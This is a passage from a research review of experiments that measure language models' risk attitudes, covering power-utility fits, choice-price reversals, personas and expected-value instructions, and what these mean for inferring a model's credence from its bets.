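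Ge and colleagues also fitted an exponent, a probability-weighting parameter and two measures of how decisively each model responds to differences in value. The exponents are similar for the commercial reasoning models (0.81 to 0.87) and the conversational models (0.79 to 0.93), and the fitted difference between the two groups is mostly in decisiveness. But three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate so many parameters precisely. GPT-5.1's exponent is 0.87 in the main fit, which is outside its own confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. The exponent for the human participants is 0.87 with one version of the formula and 0.04 with another. Ge and colleagues advise relying on the broad comparisons instead of the exact values.

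Their other experiment didn't state the odds, which makes it closer to a bet on a fact. The models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and had to estimate the chances themselves. All the commercial models moved away from expected value, the reasoning models moderately and the conversational ones dramatically. A model that looks risk-neutral when it is given the probabilities may be much less so when it has to estimate them.

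### Twelve models that all avoid risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found models to be less risk-neutral on a different task. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, to choose between two annual financial portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. For open models, the researchers read the model's scores for each letter, and for the others they mostly repeated the question and counted the answers.

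They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A risk-neutral model has β = 0. The estimate was positive for all twelve, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Take a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. A risk-neutral model would swap it for one with a standard deviation of 10% only if the return were at least as high. By these estimates, Qwen3-8B would accept a return of 7.4% and GPT-4o about 4%. Ministral would accept even 2%, the lowest return in the experiment.

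Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked portfolios consistently, but irrelevant details affected how strong their preferences were. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o nearly always picked the same letter, so the researchers swapped the labels and used both answers to cancel this bias. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. These effects matter most when a model is close to indifferent, and experimenters look for a price near that point.

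### Why the results disagree

One reason is that Buchanan and Foster tested no reasoning models, and several of their commercial models are old by 2026 standards. But the choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on their dollar gambles, and it stayed within 4% of neutrality at every level of stakes.

Unlike the portfolio prompt, the prompt for those gambles asked for an explanation before the answer and didn't mention investing. Either difference could matter. In the token experiment, early OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they explained their reasoning first. In the stories, even otherwise neutral models were cautious with the pension fund, perhaps because their training text contains a lot of advice about prudent investment. Inability to calculate is a less likely cause, since the portfolio prompt gave the expected returns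 and a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger one. To separate the effects of format and subject, researchers would have to give the same models both tasks, with and without reasoning before the answer.

The studies also use different standards. Buchanan and Foster call a model risk-averse if β is reliably above zero, and their hundreds of menus let them detect small departures from zero. Qwen3-8B's β implies a certainty equivalent of 6.9% for the pension fund's even chance of 12% or 2%, against an expected return of 7%. Even Ministral's implies 6.7%, a premium of about 5%, which Mikaelson and colleagues would count as close to neutral. This extrapolates the formula to a smaller risk than any in the portfolio experiment, but it shows that "risk-averse" and "near neutral" can describe the same behaviour. It also suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's much larger premium on the pension fund comes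 from the story, and not just from a general dislike of variation in returns.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

All these experiments use choices to infer risk attitudes. The $100 ticket question requires a price instead, and models' choices can conflict with the prices they name. A preregistered experiment gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one, and their expected values were equal or fairly close. In separate conversations, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

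At the lowest reasoning settings, the model's choice between two gambles conflicted with the prices it put on them 48.4% of the time. At the highest settings, this fell to 30.7%. In most conflicts, the model chose the likely small prize but put a higher price on the unlikely large one, a pattern psychologists found in people in the 1970s. Random variation between conversations can't explain all of the conflicts, because no matter how the choices and prices are paired, at least 34.2% must conflict at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. Conflicts were rare when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

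Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $300 and another offers a 20% chance of $1,400. With power utility, a model that chooses the first must have an exponent below 0.90, and a model that puts a higher price on the second must have an exponent above 0.90, so no single exponent fits a model that does both. Adding probability weighting doesn't explain the reversal, because any rule that gives each gamble a single value ranks them the same way for both questions. Models may give more weight to the size of the prize when they price a gamble and more weight to the chance of winning when they choose between gambles. They may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

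The disagreement rate doesn't show how far apart the two attitudes are, since a slight difference can reverse a close comparison. But even a moderate gap would affect an inferred credence. Suppose a model with a credence of 0.6 in E behaves as if ρ were 0.7 when it chooses and 1.1 when it names a price. It switches from the ticket to a sure sum at about $48, but prices the ticket at $63. An observer who assumes risk neutrality would infer a credence of 0.48 from the choices and 0.63 from the price, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether the model's credence in E is above 0.5.

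A credence inferred from one kind of question should therefore be checked with another kind. If researchers use gambles with stated odds to correct for curvature, they should ask for the same type of response, either a price or a choice, in those gambles and in the questions used to infer the credence. An instruction that makes a model's choices risk-neutral may not do the same for the prices it gives.

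### Where an instruction has something to change

If GPT-5.6 Sol switches at 9.5 tokens before an instruction to maximize expected value, it will probably switch there afterwards too, whether it follows the instruction or ignores it. Near-neutral models are still useful for checking whether an instruction does harm by pushing them away from neutrality. But to find out whether an instruction removes curvature, researchers need cases where the default is far from neutral, such as Claude Opus 5 choosing for a person, GPT-5.6 Sol gambling with millions of dollars, or a conversational model answering with a single letter.

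Even in those cases, an instruction's effect depends on why the model is cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues found that adding "your goal is to maximize X" accounted for most of the variation between versions of the prompt in some stories, including one about farm policy. Choices hardly moved in stories where the bad outcome set off a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. If an instruction does get Opus 5 to gamble with the pension fund, it may work by telling the model to disregard the retirees, without changing how the model values gains and losses in a bet on a fact.

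## Instructions to be rational or to maximize expected value, in gambles with stated odds

Researchers studying gambles with stated odds have mostly given models instructions that are close to, but not the same as, an instruction to be risk-neutral. They have told models to be rational or to calculate an expected value, or have given them a utility function or a price for a coin toss.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, studied the instruction to be rational by giving twelve models sixteen questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. The models, which include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, came out between 2022 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Comparing the same models with and without an instruction is more useful. The researchers asked each model each question 100 times and classed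 each answer as rational, the typical human error, or neither. For the preference questions, rational meant consistent with expected utility.

Bini and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who decides by expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and by 3.3 points on the belief questions. The belief result is significant only at the 10% level, and the share of typical human errors on those questions hardly changed. They call the improvement modest. Without any instruction, GPT-4 gave mostly human-like answers to three of the six preference questions, so a gain of about four points leaves most of the errors uncorrected. Asking the model to be a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers to the preference questions by 3.9 points.

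The small gain on belief questions, if real, would be a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's credence. Expected utility theory covers how to choose given a set of probabilities, but not how to estimate them, and two of the belief questions require the model to state a probability. If the instruction alters those answers, it changes the probabilities the model reports as well as its attitude to risk.

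### What the scoring rewards

One of the preference questions shows how much "rational" differs from "risk-neutral" here. In the first scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. No utility function over final wealth can explain this pattern unless they are indifferent between the two options.

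Bini and colleagues count a pair of answers as rational only if the model takes the certain option both times. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer the certain option, because every option has an expected value of $1,500. If it chose at random, its answers would be scored "rational" a quarter of the time, "human-like" a quarter of the time, and "neither" half the time. An instruction that made a model perfectly risk-neutral could therefore appear to fail on this question, while one that made it consistently cautious would get full marks.

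### A procedure that prescribes risk aversion

The researchers also tried two longer prompts that both began with the rational-investor sentence. They tested these on three questions from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility.

The first prompt told the model to list the possible levels of final wealth for each option, compute the utility of each level, weight the utilities by their probabilities, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total. Rational answers were about 10 points less common than with the single sentence alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the standard format required the choice first and a short explanation afterwards. If the researchers kept that format for this prompt, a model could use the steps to guide its choice only by working through them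 silently.

Even perfect obedience to this procedure would not make a model risk-neutral, because the second step specifies a "globally concave utility function". This is an instruction to be risk-averse by an unspecified amount. Suppose a model with a credence of 0.6 in E already owns the ticket that pays $100 if E is true, and obeys by using logarithmic utility. If its other wealth is W, the lowest price P at which it will sell the ticket satisfies

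W + P = (W + 100)^0.6 · W^0.4.

P is about $52 if the model imagines that it has $100, about $59 if it imagines $1,000, and $59.99 if it imagines $100,000. When the chooser is rich, a concave function of total wealth is almost straight over a range of $100, so the instruction could work nearly as well as an instruction to be risk-neutral. But the experimenter would have to state the wealth, and the model would have to use it. Otherwise, an observer who divides the price by 100 could infer a credence anywhere from 0.52 to 0.60, even though the model's actual credence is the same.

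The second long prompt summarized the main findings of prospect theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. Compared with the single-sentence prompt, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. Another possible explanation is that the models reproduced the human behavior described in the summary. The significance tests treat each question as one independent cluster, and there are only three questions, so this large drop may not hold for other gambles.

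### Reasoning that the model reports after choosing

To find out how the single sentence works, the researchers used mediation analysis, which checks whether a treatment acts through an intermediate variable. They tested two candidates that the models output with each answer: a confidence score and a label for the reasoning as mainly intuitive or mainly analytical.

On the preference questions, the rational-investor sentence raised the share of answers with a reported confidence above 0.9 by 6.6 percentage points, and the share whose reasoning the models labelled analytical by 11.4 points. Answers labelled analytical were 40 points more likely to be rational. At that difference, 11.4 points more analytical answers would mean about 4.6 points more rational ones, slightly more than the sentence's entire effect of 4.3 points. When the researchers held reported confidence and reasoning type constant,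 the effect fell to less than 0.1 points. They conclude that the instruction works through confidence and type of reasoning.

The answer format weakens that conclusion. It put the choice first, then the confidence score and explanation, and the reasoning label last. A model that answers in that order has chosen before it labels its reasoning, so the label can't have caused the choice. The label may still reflect something that did, such as a calculation the model didn't write down. Or the model may have picked "analytical" because a rational investor would say that. In either case, the analysis shows no sign that the models came to value money differently.

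### Calculating an expected value without being told to maximize it

If an instruction works by making a model calculate, asking for the calculation directly should have a similar effect. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the calculation in the St. Petersburg game. In their version, the prize starts at $2 and doubles each time a fair coin lands tails, until the first heads ends the game. The chance of winning 2^n dollars is 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

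The ordinary prompt asked only for the most the model would pay to play. The expected-value-first prompt asked it to calculate the expected value and then state the most it would pay, but did not tell it to maximize anything. The researchers had excluded models that could not calculate the game's expected value.

With the temperature set to zero, which makes a model's answers as consistent as possible, three of the 28 models offered an infinite sum under the ordinary prompt, and five did so when they had to calculate the expected value first. The other 23 in the second case still bid a finite sum, although the expected value was infinite. The median bid was $20 with the ordinary prompt and $10 with the other. Both prompts asked for a specific number of dollars, which discouraged infinite answers, and the ordinary one gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples. Even so, the result shows that a model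 can calculate an expected value and still bid less.

Huang and colleagues also changed the game in ways that put a definite limit on what a risk-neutral chooser would bid. In one version, the game stops after 20 tosses and pays 2^20 dollars if none of them lands heads. The expected value is $21, with $1 from each of the 20 tosses on which the first head could land and $1 from the outcome with no heads. Other versions give the model a sum of money to play with, or a job. The table shows how many models bid at the mathematical limit at temperature zero, and the researchers include infinite bids in that count.

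| Version of the game | Bid at the limit | Ordinary prompt | Expected value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | $21 | 25 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| $10,000 to spend on 100 plays | $100 per play | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| $100 or $10,000 in total | everything the model has | 13 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| A low-, middle- or high-income job | an infinite or similarly extreme sum | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |

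Asking the models to calculate made no difference in the 20-toss game, because nearly all of them were already bidding its expected value. It had the most effect when the prompt stated a budget. Seven more models offered their whole budget over 100 plays, and five more offered all the money they had. A risk-neutral player would do this, because the game's expected value exceeds any price. But the player has an even chance of winning only $2, and most users would not want a model to stake $10,000 on those terms.

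The 20-toss game is a sensitive test of curvature in the utility function because much of its expected value comes from unlikely large prizes. A chooser with ρ = 0.88 would pay only about $13 to play, and even one with ρ = 0.99 would pay about $20. Judging by this game alone, most of the models appear to have an almost perfectly linear utility function.

The original game never pays less than the 20-toss version, and it pays at least twice as much if the first 20 tosses all land tails. A chooser with ρ = 0.88 would therefore pay more for it, about $16. Yet with the ordinary prompt, the median bid for the original game was $20, while 25 of the models bid $21 or more for the shorter game. At least ten models must have bid more for the shorter game, though it is the worse of the two, and no utility function that rises with money can explain that. The models seem to switch methods, giving the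 expected value when it is finite and a sensible-sounding sum when it isn't.

Under the ordinary prompt, the models had to answer with only a number, and most had extended reasoning switched off. They still arrived at $21, either from their training text or by calculating it without writing out the steps.

### A risk attitude where none is needed

An instruction meant to change only a model's utility function should not affect decisions that don't depend on that function. A second-price auction is a good test of this. Each bidder privately submits a bid for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever their attitude to risk.

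Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth $30 to a bidder who considers bidding $27. If the highest rival bid is $20, either bid wins and the price is $20. If the highest rival bid is $35, either bid loses. If it is $28, the bid of $27 loses, while a bid of $30 would win and make a profit of $2. The lower bid is never better and is sometimes worse. Bidding more than $30 is also never better, because it changes the outcome only when it makes the bidder pay more than the item is worth. The argument uses no probabilities and assumes only that the bidder prefers more money to less, so it holds whatever the bidder's attitude to risk.

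Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three bidders, whose values for the item ranged from $0 to $49. They chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these older models still make mistakes in the task. Ross, Kim and Lo had told GPT-4 to be risk-averse or risk-seeking, whereas Zhu and colleagues defined each attitude by the price a persona would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The risk-neutral persona would pay $5, the risk-averse one $4 and the risk-seeking one $6. With power utility, those prices correspond to exponents of 1, about 0.76 and about 1.36.

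Without a persona, the models bid an average of $2.67 less than the item was worth to them. The risk-neutral persona reduced this shortfall to $1.82, and the risk-averse persona increased it to $4.71. The risk-seeking persona affected Claude 3.5 Haiku the most, and that model then bid an average of $8.40 too much. A change in utility curvature alone cannot explain any of these shifts, because a bidder who understands the rules makes the same bid with any of the three exponents.

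The models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written plans often recommended bidding a little below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense in an auction where winners pay their own bid. But such a misunderstanding doesn't explain the effect of the risk-averse persona either. In the standard theory of such auctions, risk-averse bidders bid more than risk-neutral ones, because they give up some profit for a better chance of winning. The persona made the models bid less, seemingly because they took "risk-averse" to mean reluctant to spend money, which is largely unrelated to the curvature of a utility function.

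The effect of the risk-averse persona remains significant after a correction for the number of prompts compared, but not in a check across the four models. The plans changed more than the bids. The share of plans that mentioned risk rose from 29% to 99%. With the risk-seeking persona, the share with aggressive language rose from 6% to 66%, while the average absolute error hardly changed. A model's statement that it is now risk-neutral or risk-seeking is therefore poor evidence of how it will bet.

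The improvement under the risk-neutral persona doesn't show that the models had been too cautious before. A short explanation that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price, reduced the shortfall to $1.53 without mentioning attitudes to risk. The persona may have helped similarly, by directing the models' attention to the item's value.

This matters when a bid is supposed to reveal a credence. The item in these auctions is worth $24.50 on average, so a shortfall of $1.82 is about 7%. If a risk-neutral model with a credence of 0.6 shaded its bid for the $100 ticket by the same proportion, it would bid about $56. An observer would infer a credence of 0.56 and might attribute the difference to curvature that the instruction had failed to remove.

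Zhu and colleagues also tested the personas on a procedure for assigning four students to four schools. Each student ranks the schools and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. Since a rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next school, an honest ranking is best whatever the others do. The prompt gives the student's true order of preference, so the model only has to copy it to submit the best ranking.

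Without a persona, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. The risk-averse persona raised this to about 19%. The risk-neutral persona also made the rankings worse, but by less. The prompt mentioned which schools were popular and how much priority the student had at each, and an attitude to risk may have led the models to use this information, which they should have ignored.

Tasks like these could serve as a control for any risk instruction. If the instruction changes a model's answers on tasks where its attitude to risk should make no difference, then it has side effects, which are likely to appear in bets on facts too.

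### Writing the utility function into the prompt

Stating the utility function is more exact. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) includes a version of this in a study of how stories affect models' choices. Every decision had three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points.

In one story, the model coaches a team in the last two minutes of a championship game. Pooled across five models, the responses favored the certain option 89% of the time when the scores were level and the riskiest option 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. This may be good coaching rather than a bias. Half a point is useless to a team 15 points behind, and if only the result matters, the value of points is not proportional to their number.

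Payne then removed the stories and gave the decision to GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in mathematical notation. The problem included a linear value function, V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the gain or loss from a reference point. Both models rated the options equally good every time, for both gains and losses. In one answer, o3 wrote that the function was linear and that "the decision maker is risk-neutral", and calculated an expected value of 0.5 for each option.

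Payne concludes that the biases come from the language of the stories and disappear without it. But the mathematical version both removed the story and supplied a utility function, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Adding the linear utility function to the championship story, or leaving it out of the mathematical problem, could separate the two effects. o3 also wrote about "the decision maker" in its answer. It was solving a problem about an agent with a given utility function, which it could do without sharing that agent's preferences.

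In the last variation, the models had to choose one of the three options, and the difference between gains and losses still didn't return. Because the options had equal expected values, even a model that always takes the certain half-point may be using risk only to break ties. In one of the military stories, o3 calculated that the options were equal, wrote that "risk becomes the decisive variable", and chose to negotiate. In another, it again found the options equal but chose a gamble, citing the need for deterrence.

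A preference that only breaks ties stops affecting choices as soon as the expected values differ. If the certain option falls from 0.5 points to 0.49, a model that uses risk only to break ties will gamble, while a model with ρ = 0.88 will keep taking the certain option until it falls below about 0.455. A cautious tie-break therefore doesn't distort the probability an observer infers from the certain amount at which a model switches.

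### Where the number comes from

Suppose an instruction worked fully, so that the model priced every gamble with stated odds at its expected value, bid its values in second-price auctions, and gave the same prices when the story around a gamble changed. Its prices would still only reflect the odds in the prompt. If the prompt gave E a probability of 30%, the model would offer $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if E happens, even if it would have thought E almost certain without the stated odds.

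The 20-toss game requires slightly more of the model, which has to derive the probability of each prize from the rules. But these probabilities follow from the statement that the coin is fair, so everyone who calculates the expected value correctly gets $21. In a bet on an unknown fact, the expected value can't be derived from the prompt. The model has to supply the probability itself, and its skill at arithmetic doesn't determine which probability it will use.

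## Personas, personality traits and graded risk instructions

To measure how a persona prompt changes a model's attitude to risk, researchers give the model the same gambles first without the persona and then with it, and record its choices or certainty equivalents. They fit the same utility function to both sets of answers and compare the parameters. Stating the odds keeps the model's own probability estimates from affecting the comparison, as long as the character it plays accepts those odds.

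The gambles have to cover many probabilities to separate utility curvature from probability weighting. Suppose a model prices a 60% chance of $100 at $60 on its own and at a little under $50 with a persona. If the persona lowered the utility exponent ρ from 1 to 0.7, the model should price a 5% chance of $100 at only $1.40. If utility stayed linear and the persona introduced probability weighting with φ = 0.6, the price of the 5% chance should rise to $13. Alternatively, the persona may have made the model erratic, and the new price is just the average of widely scattered answers.

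### Traits from a personality questionnaire

Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, built personas from the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They told GPT-4o to answer in keeping with a list of adjectives for one trait at a time. One prompt for low conscientiousness begins "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible". By changing the adjectives and their strength, they produced five levels of each trait.

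For each gamble, they asked for the smallest sum the model would accept instead, and had it give its reasons before the sum. They then fitted cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, which values gains and losses separately:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^β for losses.

The exponent α plays the same role as ρ, so a value below 1 means risk aversion about gains. A β below 1 means risk seeking about losses. A loss of $100 is then less than twice as bad as a loss of $50, so the chooser will gamble to avoid a certain loss. A λ above 1 means loss aversion. The theory also includes the probability weighting formula that Ross, Kim and Lo used. If every parameter equals 1, the chooser maximizes expected value.

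Without a persona, GPT-4o came close to risk neutrality. On the 56 gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had given 25 graduate students, its median answer equalled the expected value in nearly every case. For an even chance of $100, it answered $50, while the students' median was $36. These well-known gambles may have been in GPT-4o's training text, but a model that had memorized the human answers would have given $36. On another 56 gambles, which mixed gains and losses, α was slightly below 1 and the other parameters were statistically indistinguishable from 1.

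The next table shows how each parameter correlated with the strength of each trait in the prompt. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level.

| Parameter | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (gains) | 0.63* | 0.28* | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| β (losses) | 0.44* | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| λ (loss aversion) | −0.55* | −0.46* | −0.68* | −0.30* | 0.37* |

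Openness is the only trait that clearly changed both exponents. A more open persona was less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses, which is also the pattern in people. The result for extraversion and gains is much weaker. With ten runs at each of five levels, 0.28 is about the smallest correlation that is statistically significant, and a table with 15 correlations will often contain one such result by chance.

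A correlation measures how consistently a parameter moved, but not how far. Hartley and colleagues also fitted a straight line for openness, in which α rose by 0.039 per level. If the levels run from 1 to 9, as in their prompts, α rises by about 0.31 over the whole scale. A rise from 0.69 to 1, for instance, would increase the price of a ticket with a 60% chance of $100 from $48 to $60. A $12 difference would be a large error for anyone inferring a credence from the price.

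No persona made GPT-4o risk-seeking about gains or risk-averse about losses in absolute terms. Without a persona, α was already close to 1, and no persona clearly raised it above 1, so the correlation with openness must come mostly from personas low in openness, which lowered α. In these experiments, a personality prompt could move GPT-4o away from risk neutrality in only one direction, and the most open persona had little effect.

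### Cautious, or just bad at gambling

The adjectives for low openness include "unintelligent" and "unanalytical" as well as "unimaginative". A model playing an unintelligent person may skip the calculation or get it wrong on purpose, and researchers can't distinguish either behavior from a dislike of risk by fitting a curve.

The results for loss aversion fit this explanation too. λ was higher for personas that were low in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness, and for those high in neuroticism. These are the less flattering ends of the scales, with adjectives such as "careless", "gloomy", "dishonest" and "emotionally unstable". GPT-4o may have departed from expected value because it portrayed flawed people as poor decision-makers. Agreeable people tend to take fewer risks, so if GPT-4o were copying the links between personality and risk found in people, agreeable personas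 should have been more cautious, but they were less loss-averse. Hartley and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It could be tested with personas that differ in caution but have the same intelligence and character.

The method Hartley and colleagues used makes it hard to rule out noise. They chose the parameters that brought the predicted certainty equivalents closest to the model's answers, without a separate parameter for how erratic those answers were. If a careless persona named random sums between $0 and $100, its answers would average $50 whether the chance of winning was 5% or 95%, and the fitted parameters would imply extreme probability weighting. The table of correlations omits the weighting parameters, so it doesn't show whether the personas had this effect. Personas did destabilize the method of Ross, Kim and Lo, which offers the model a list of sums to accept or reject.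 When Hartley and colleagues tried it with personality prompts, the model often accepted every sum or rejected every sum, which was one reason they asked for a single sum instead.

GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, responded to openness in the opposite direction, with α falling as the prompts described a more open person. But within the low levels and within the high levels, stronger adjectives changed its choices in roughly the human direction. The reversal occurred where the prompts switched from words like "unimaginative" to words like "imaginative". GPT-4-Turbo seems to have reacted to each set of words separately instead of placing the persona on a single scale, so its response to one persona would not predict its response to the opposite one.

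### Seven grades of risk instruction

Instructions can also name the risk attitude directly, without using adjectives like "unintelligent". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models instructions at seven levels of risk preference. The levels run from −3, an "absolute and unconditional preference for maximum possible upside", to +3, an equally absolute preference for certainty. Level 0 specifies "no systematic preference for risk or certainty", the closest of the seven to an instruction to be risk-neutral.

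The models answered 350 questions, each with three options. In one, a researcher can have a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The right answer is the option an unbiased chooser would take, here the $500. GPT-4.1 judged how biased in either direction a chooser could be and still answer correctly, and gave this question a range from −1 to +3. If a question's range runs from l to u, a model with score s answers correctly with probability

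A·σ(a(s − l))·σ(a(u − s)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number a controls how steeply the probability falls at the ends of the range, and A scales the peak to 1. A model's score is the value of s that best fits its right and wrong answers, and a positive score indicates risk aversion.

For eleven of the twelve models, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the score was at least 0.90, so by this measure they followed the instructions closely. But a model with a high correlation can still make large errors in the middle of the scale. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.94, yet it scored −1.34 when told to have no preference and −0.34 when told to have a mild preference for risk. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.95 but reached only −0.27 when told to have an absolute preference for upside. The one model below 0.90 was the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. It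 scored 3.64 when told to have a "strong preference for risk", which is as risk-averse as the strongest instruction to avoid risk.

Level 0 is the more important test for anyone who wants a risk-neutral chooser. This table compares it with no instruction at all.

| Model | No instruction | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 3 14B | −0.23 | 0.03 |
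| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to Llama 70B | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to Llama 8B | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to Qwen 32B | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.79 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| o1 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

Four models scored close to zero with or without the level 0 instruction. The instruction brought four of the other eight close to zero, left two where they were, moved one further away and shifted one from strong risk seeking to risk aversion.

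The scores for GPT-4o and o1 are suspicious. Both models scored −1.34 with and without the instruction, and the measure of fit is slightly negative in all four cases, so the fitted curve does not explain their answers. The score may come from the questions or the fitting method rather than a taste for risk. Hartley and colleagues found GPT-4o almost perfectly risk-neutral when it priced gambles, though they used a different task and format.

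The measure of fit is also near zero for the models that level 0 did bring to a neutral score. This is not necessarily a bad sign, since a model that always gives the right answer has no pattern of mistakes to explain, but neither does a model that answers at random. A researcher would need the share of right answers as well as the score to tell the two apart.

Even a correct score of zero puts only loose limits on the curvature of the utility function. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate their method with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a risk-neutral chooser takes the $30 gamble, but so does any chooser with power utility and ρ between 0.63 and 1.39. Such a chooser might pay anywhere from $44 to $69 for a 60% chance of $100. The test would need many questions with close expected values to narrow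 this range.

### An instruction that isn't a utility curve

The prompt for level +2 gives the model a decision rule as well as an attitude. It tells the model to take the safer option even when its expected value is lower, unless the risky option has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the safe option's expected value. A model that applies this rule literally will give up a 60% chance of $100 for any certain sum of $30 or more. It will value a 5% chance of $100 at $2.50 and a 95% chance at $47.50.

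No single utility curve of the kind used so far gives these prices. The exponent would have to be 0.81 for the 5% chance, 0.42 for the 60% chance and 0.07 for the 95% chance. The rule leaves utility linear and halves the expected value of anything uncertain. An observer who fitted only an exponent would find that risk aversion grew with the chance of winning, and might conclude that the model was inconsistent even though it was following its instructions exactly.

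However, such a rule could work as well as risk neutrality for measuring belief. If a model reliably offered half the expected value, an observer could double its price to recover the credence. The observer needs to know how the model turns a probability into a price, and risk neutrality is just the simplest way to do that conversion.

### Personas that have to learn the odds

In the experiments described so far, the prompt stated the odds. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested personas in a game where the model had to learn the odds. The player forages at one of nine locations. Location x yields x² points, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and the player loses 10 points per attack. The player knows the rewards but learns how likely attacks are only by playing. Each agent, a separate run of Llama 3.3 70B, played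 120 rounds alone, half of them against a more dangerous predator.

The personas describe the agent's attitude to risk and its intention to seek or avoid it. The researchers wrote eight versions and found that fitted risk-taking rose steadily from the most cautious to the boldest. They kept three for the main experiment, with 800 agents. To estimate the exponent, which they call θ and which corresponds to ρ here, they assumed that an agent values location x at

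V(x)·(x²)^ρ − (1 − V(x))·10^ρ,

where V(x) is its current estimate of the chance of not being attacked there. The estimate starts at the same value for every agent and changes with experience.

| Persona | Fitted ρ | Average location | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 4.26 | 11.6 |
| Risk-averse | 0.33 | 3.11 | 7.7 |
| "Neutral" | 0.70 | 4.45 | 12.1 |
| Risk-seeking | 1.40 | 7.18 | 14.7 |

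The shifts are much larger than those Hartley and colleagues got from personality traits, and this time a persona did push the exponent well above 1. But Llama 3.3 was risk-averse in this game without a persona, and the "neutral" persona hardly changed that. With ρ = 0.70, a chooser would pay at most $48 for a ticket with a 60% chance of $100. "Neutral" seems to have meant ordinary caution, close to the human average of 0.74, rather than maximizing expected value. The average scores are consistent with this, since the risk-seeking agents earned more than the "neutral" ones, which gave up points to avoid attacks.

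Yet θ may not measure curvature alone. The fitted model assumes that every agent starts with the same beliefs about the predators, but a persona told that it dislikes risk may expect more attacks from the outset. Under the starting beliefs that Okada and colleagues assume, a risk-neutral forager prefers location 6 and one with ρ = 0.70 prefers location 5. A risk-neutral forager who thinks attacks are 25% more likely everywhere also prefers location 5. Fitting the model to that forager's choices would attribute its caution to curvature, although its utility function is linear.

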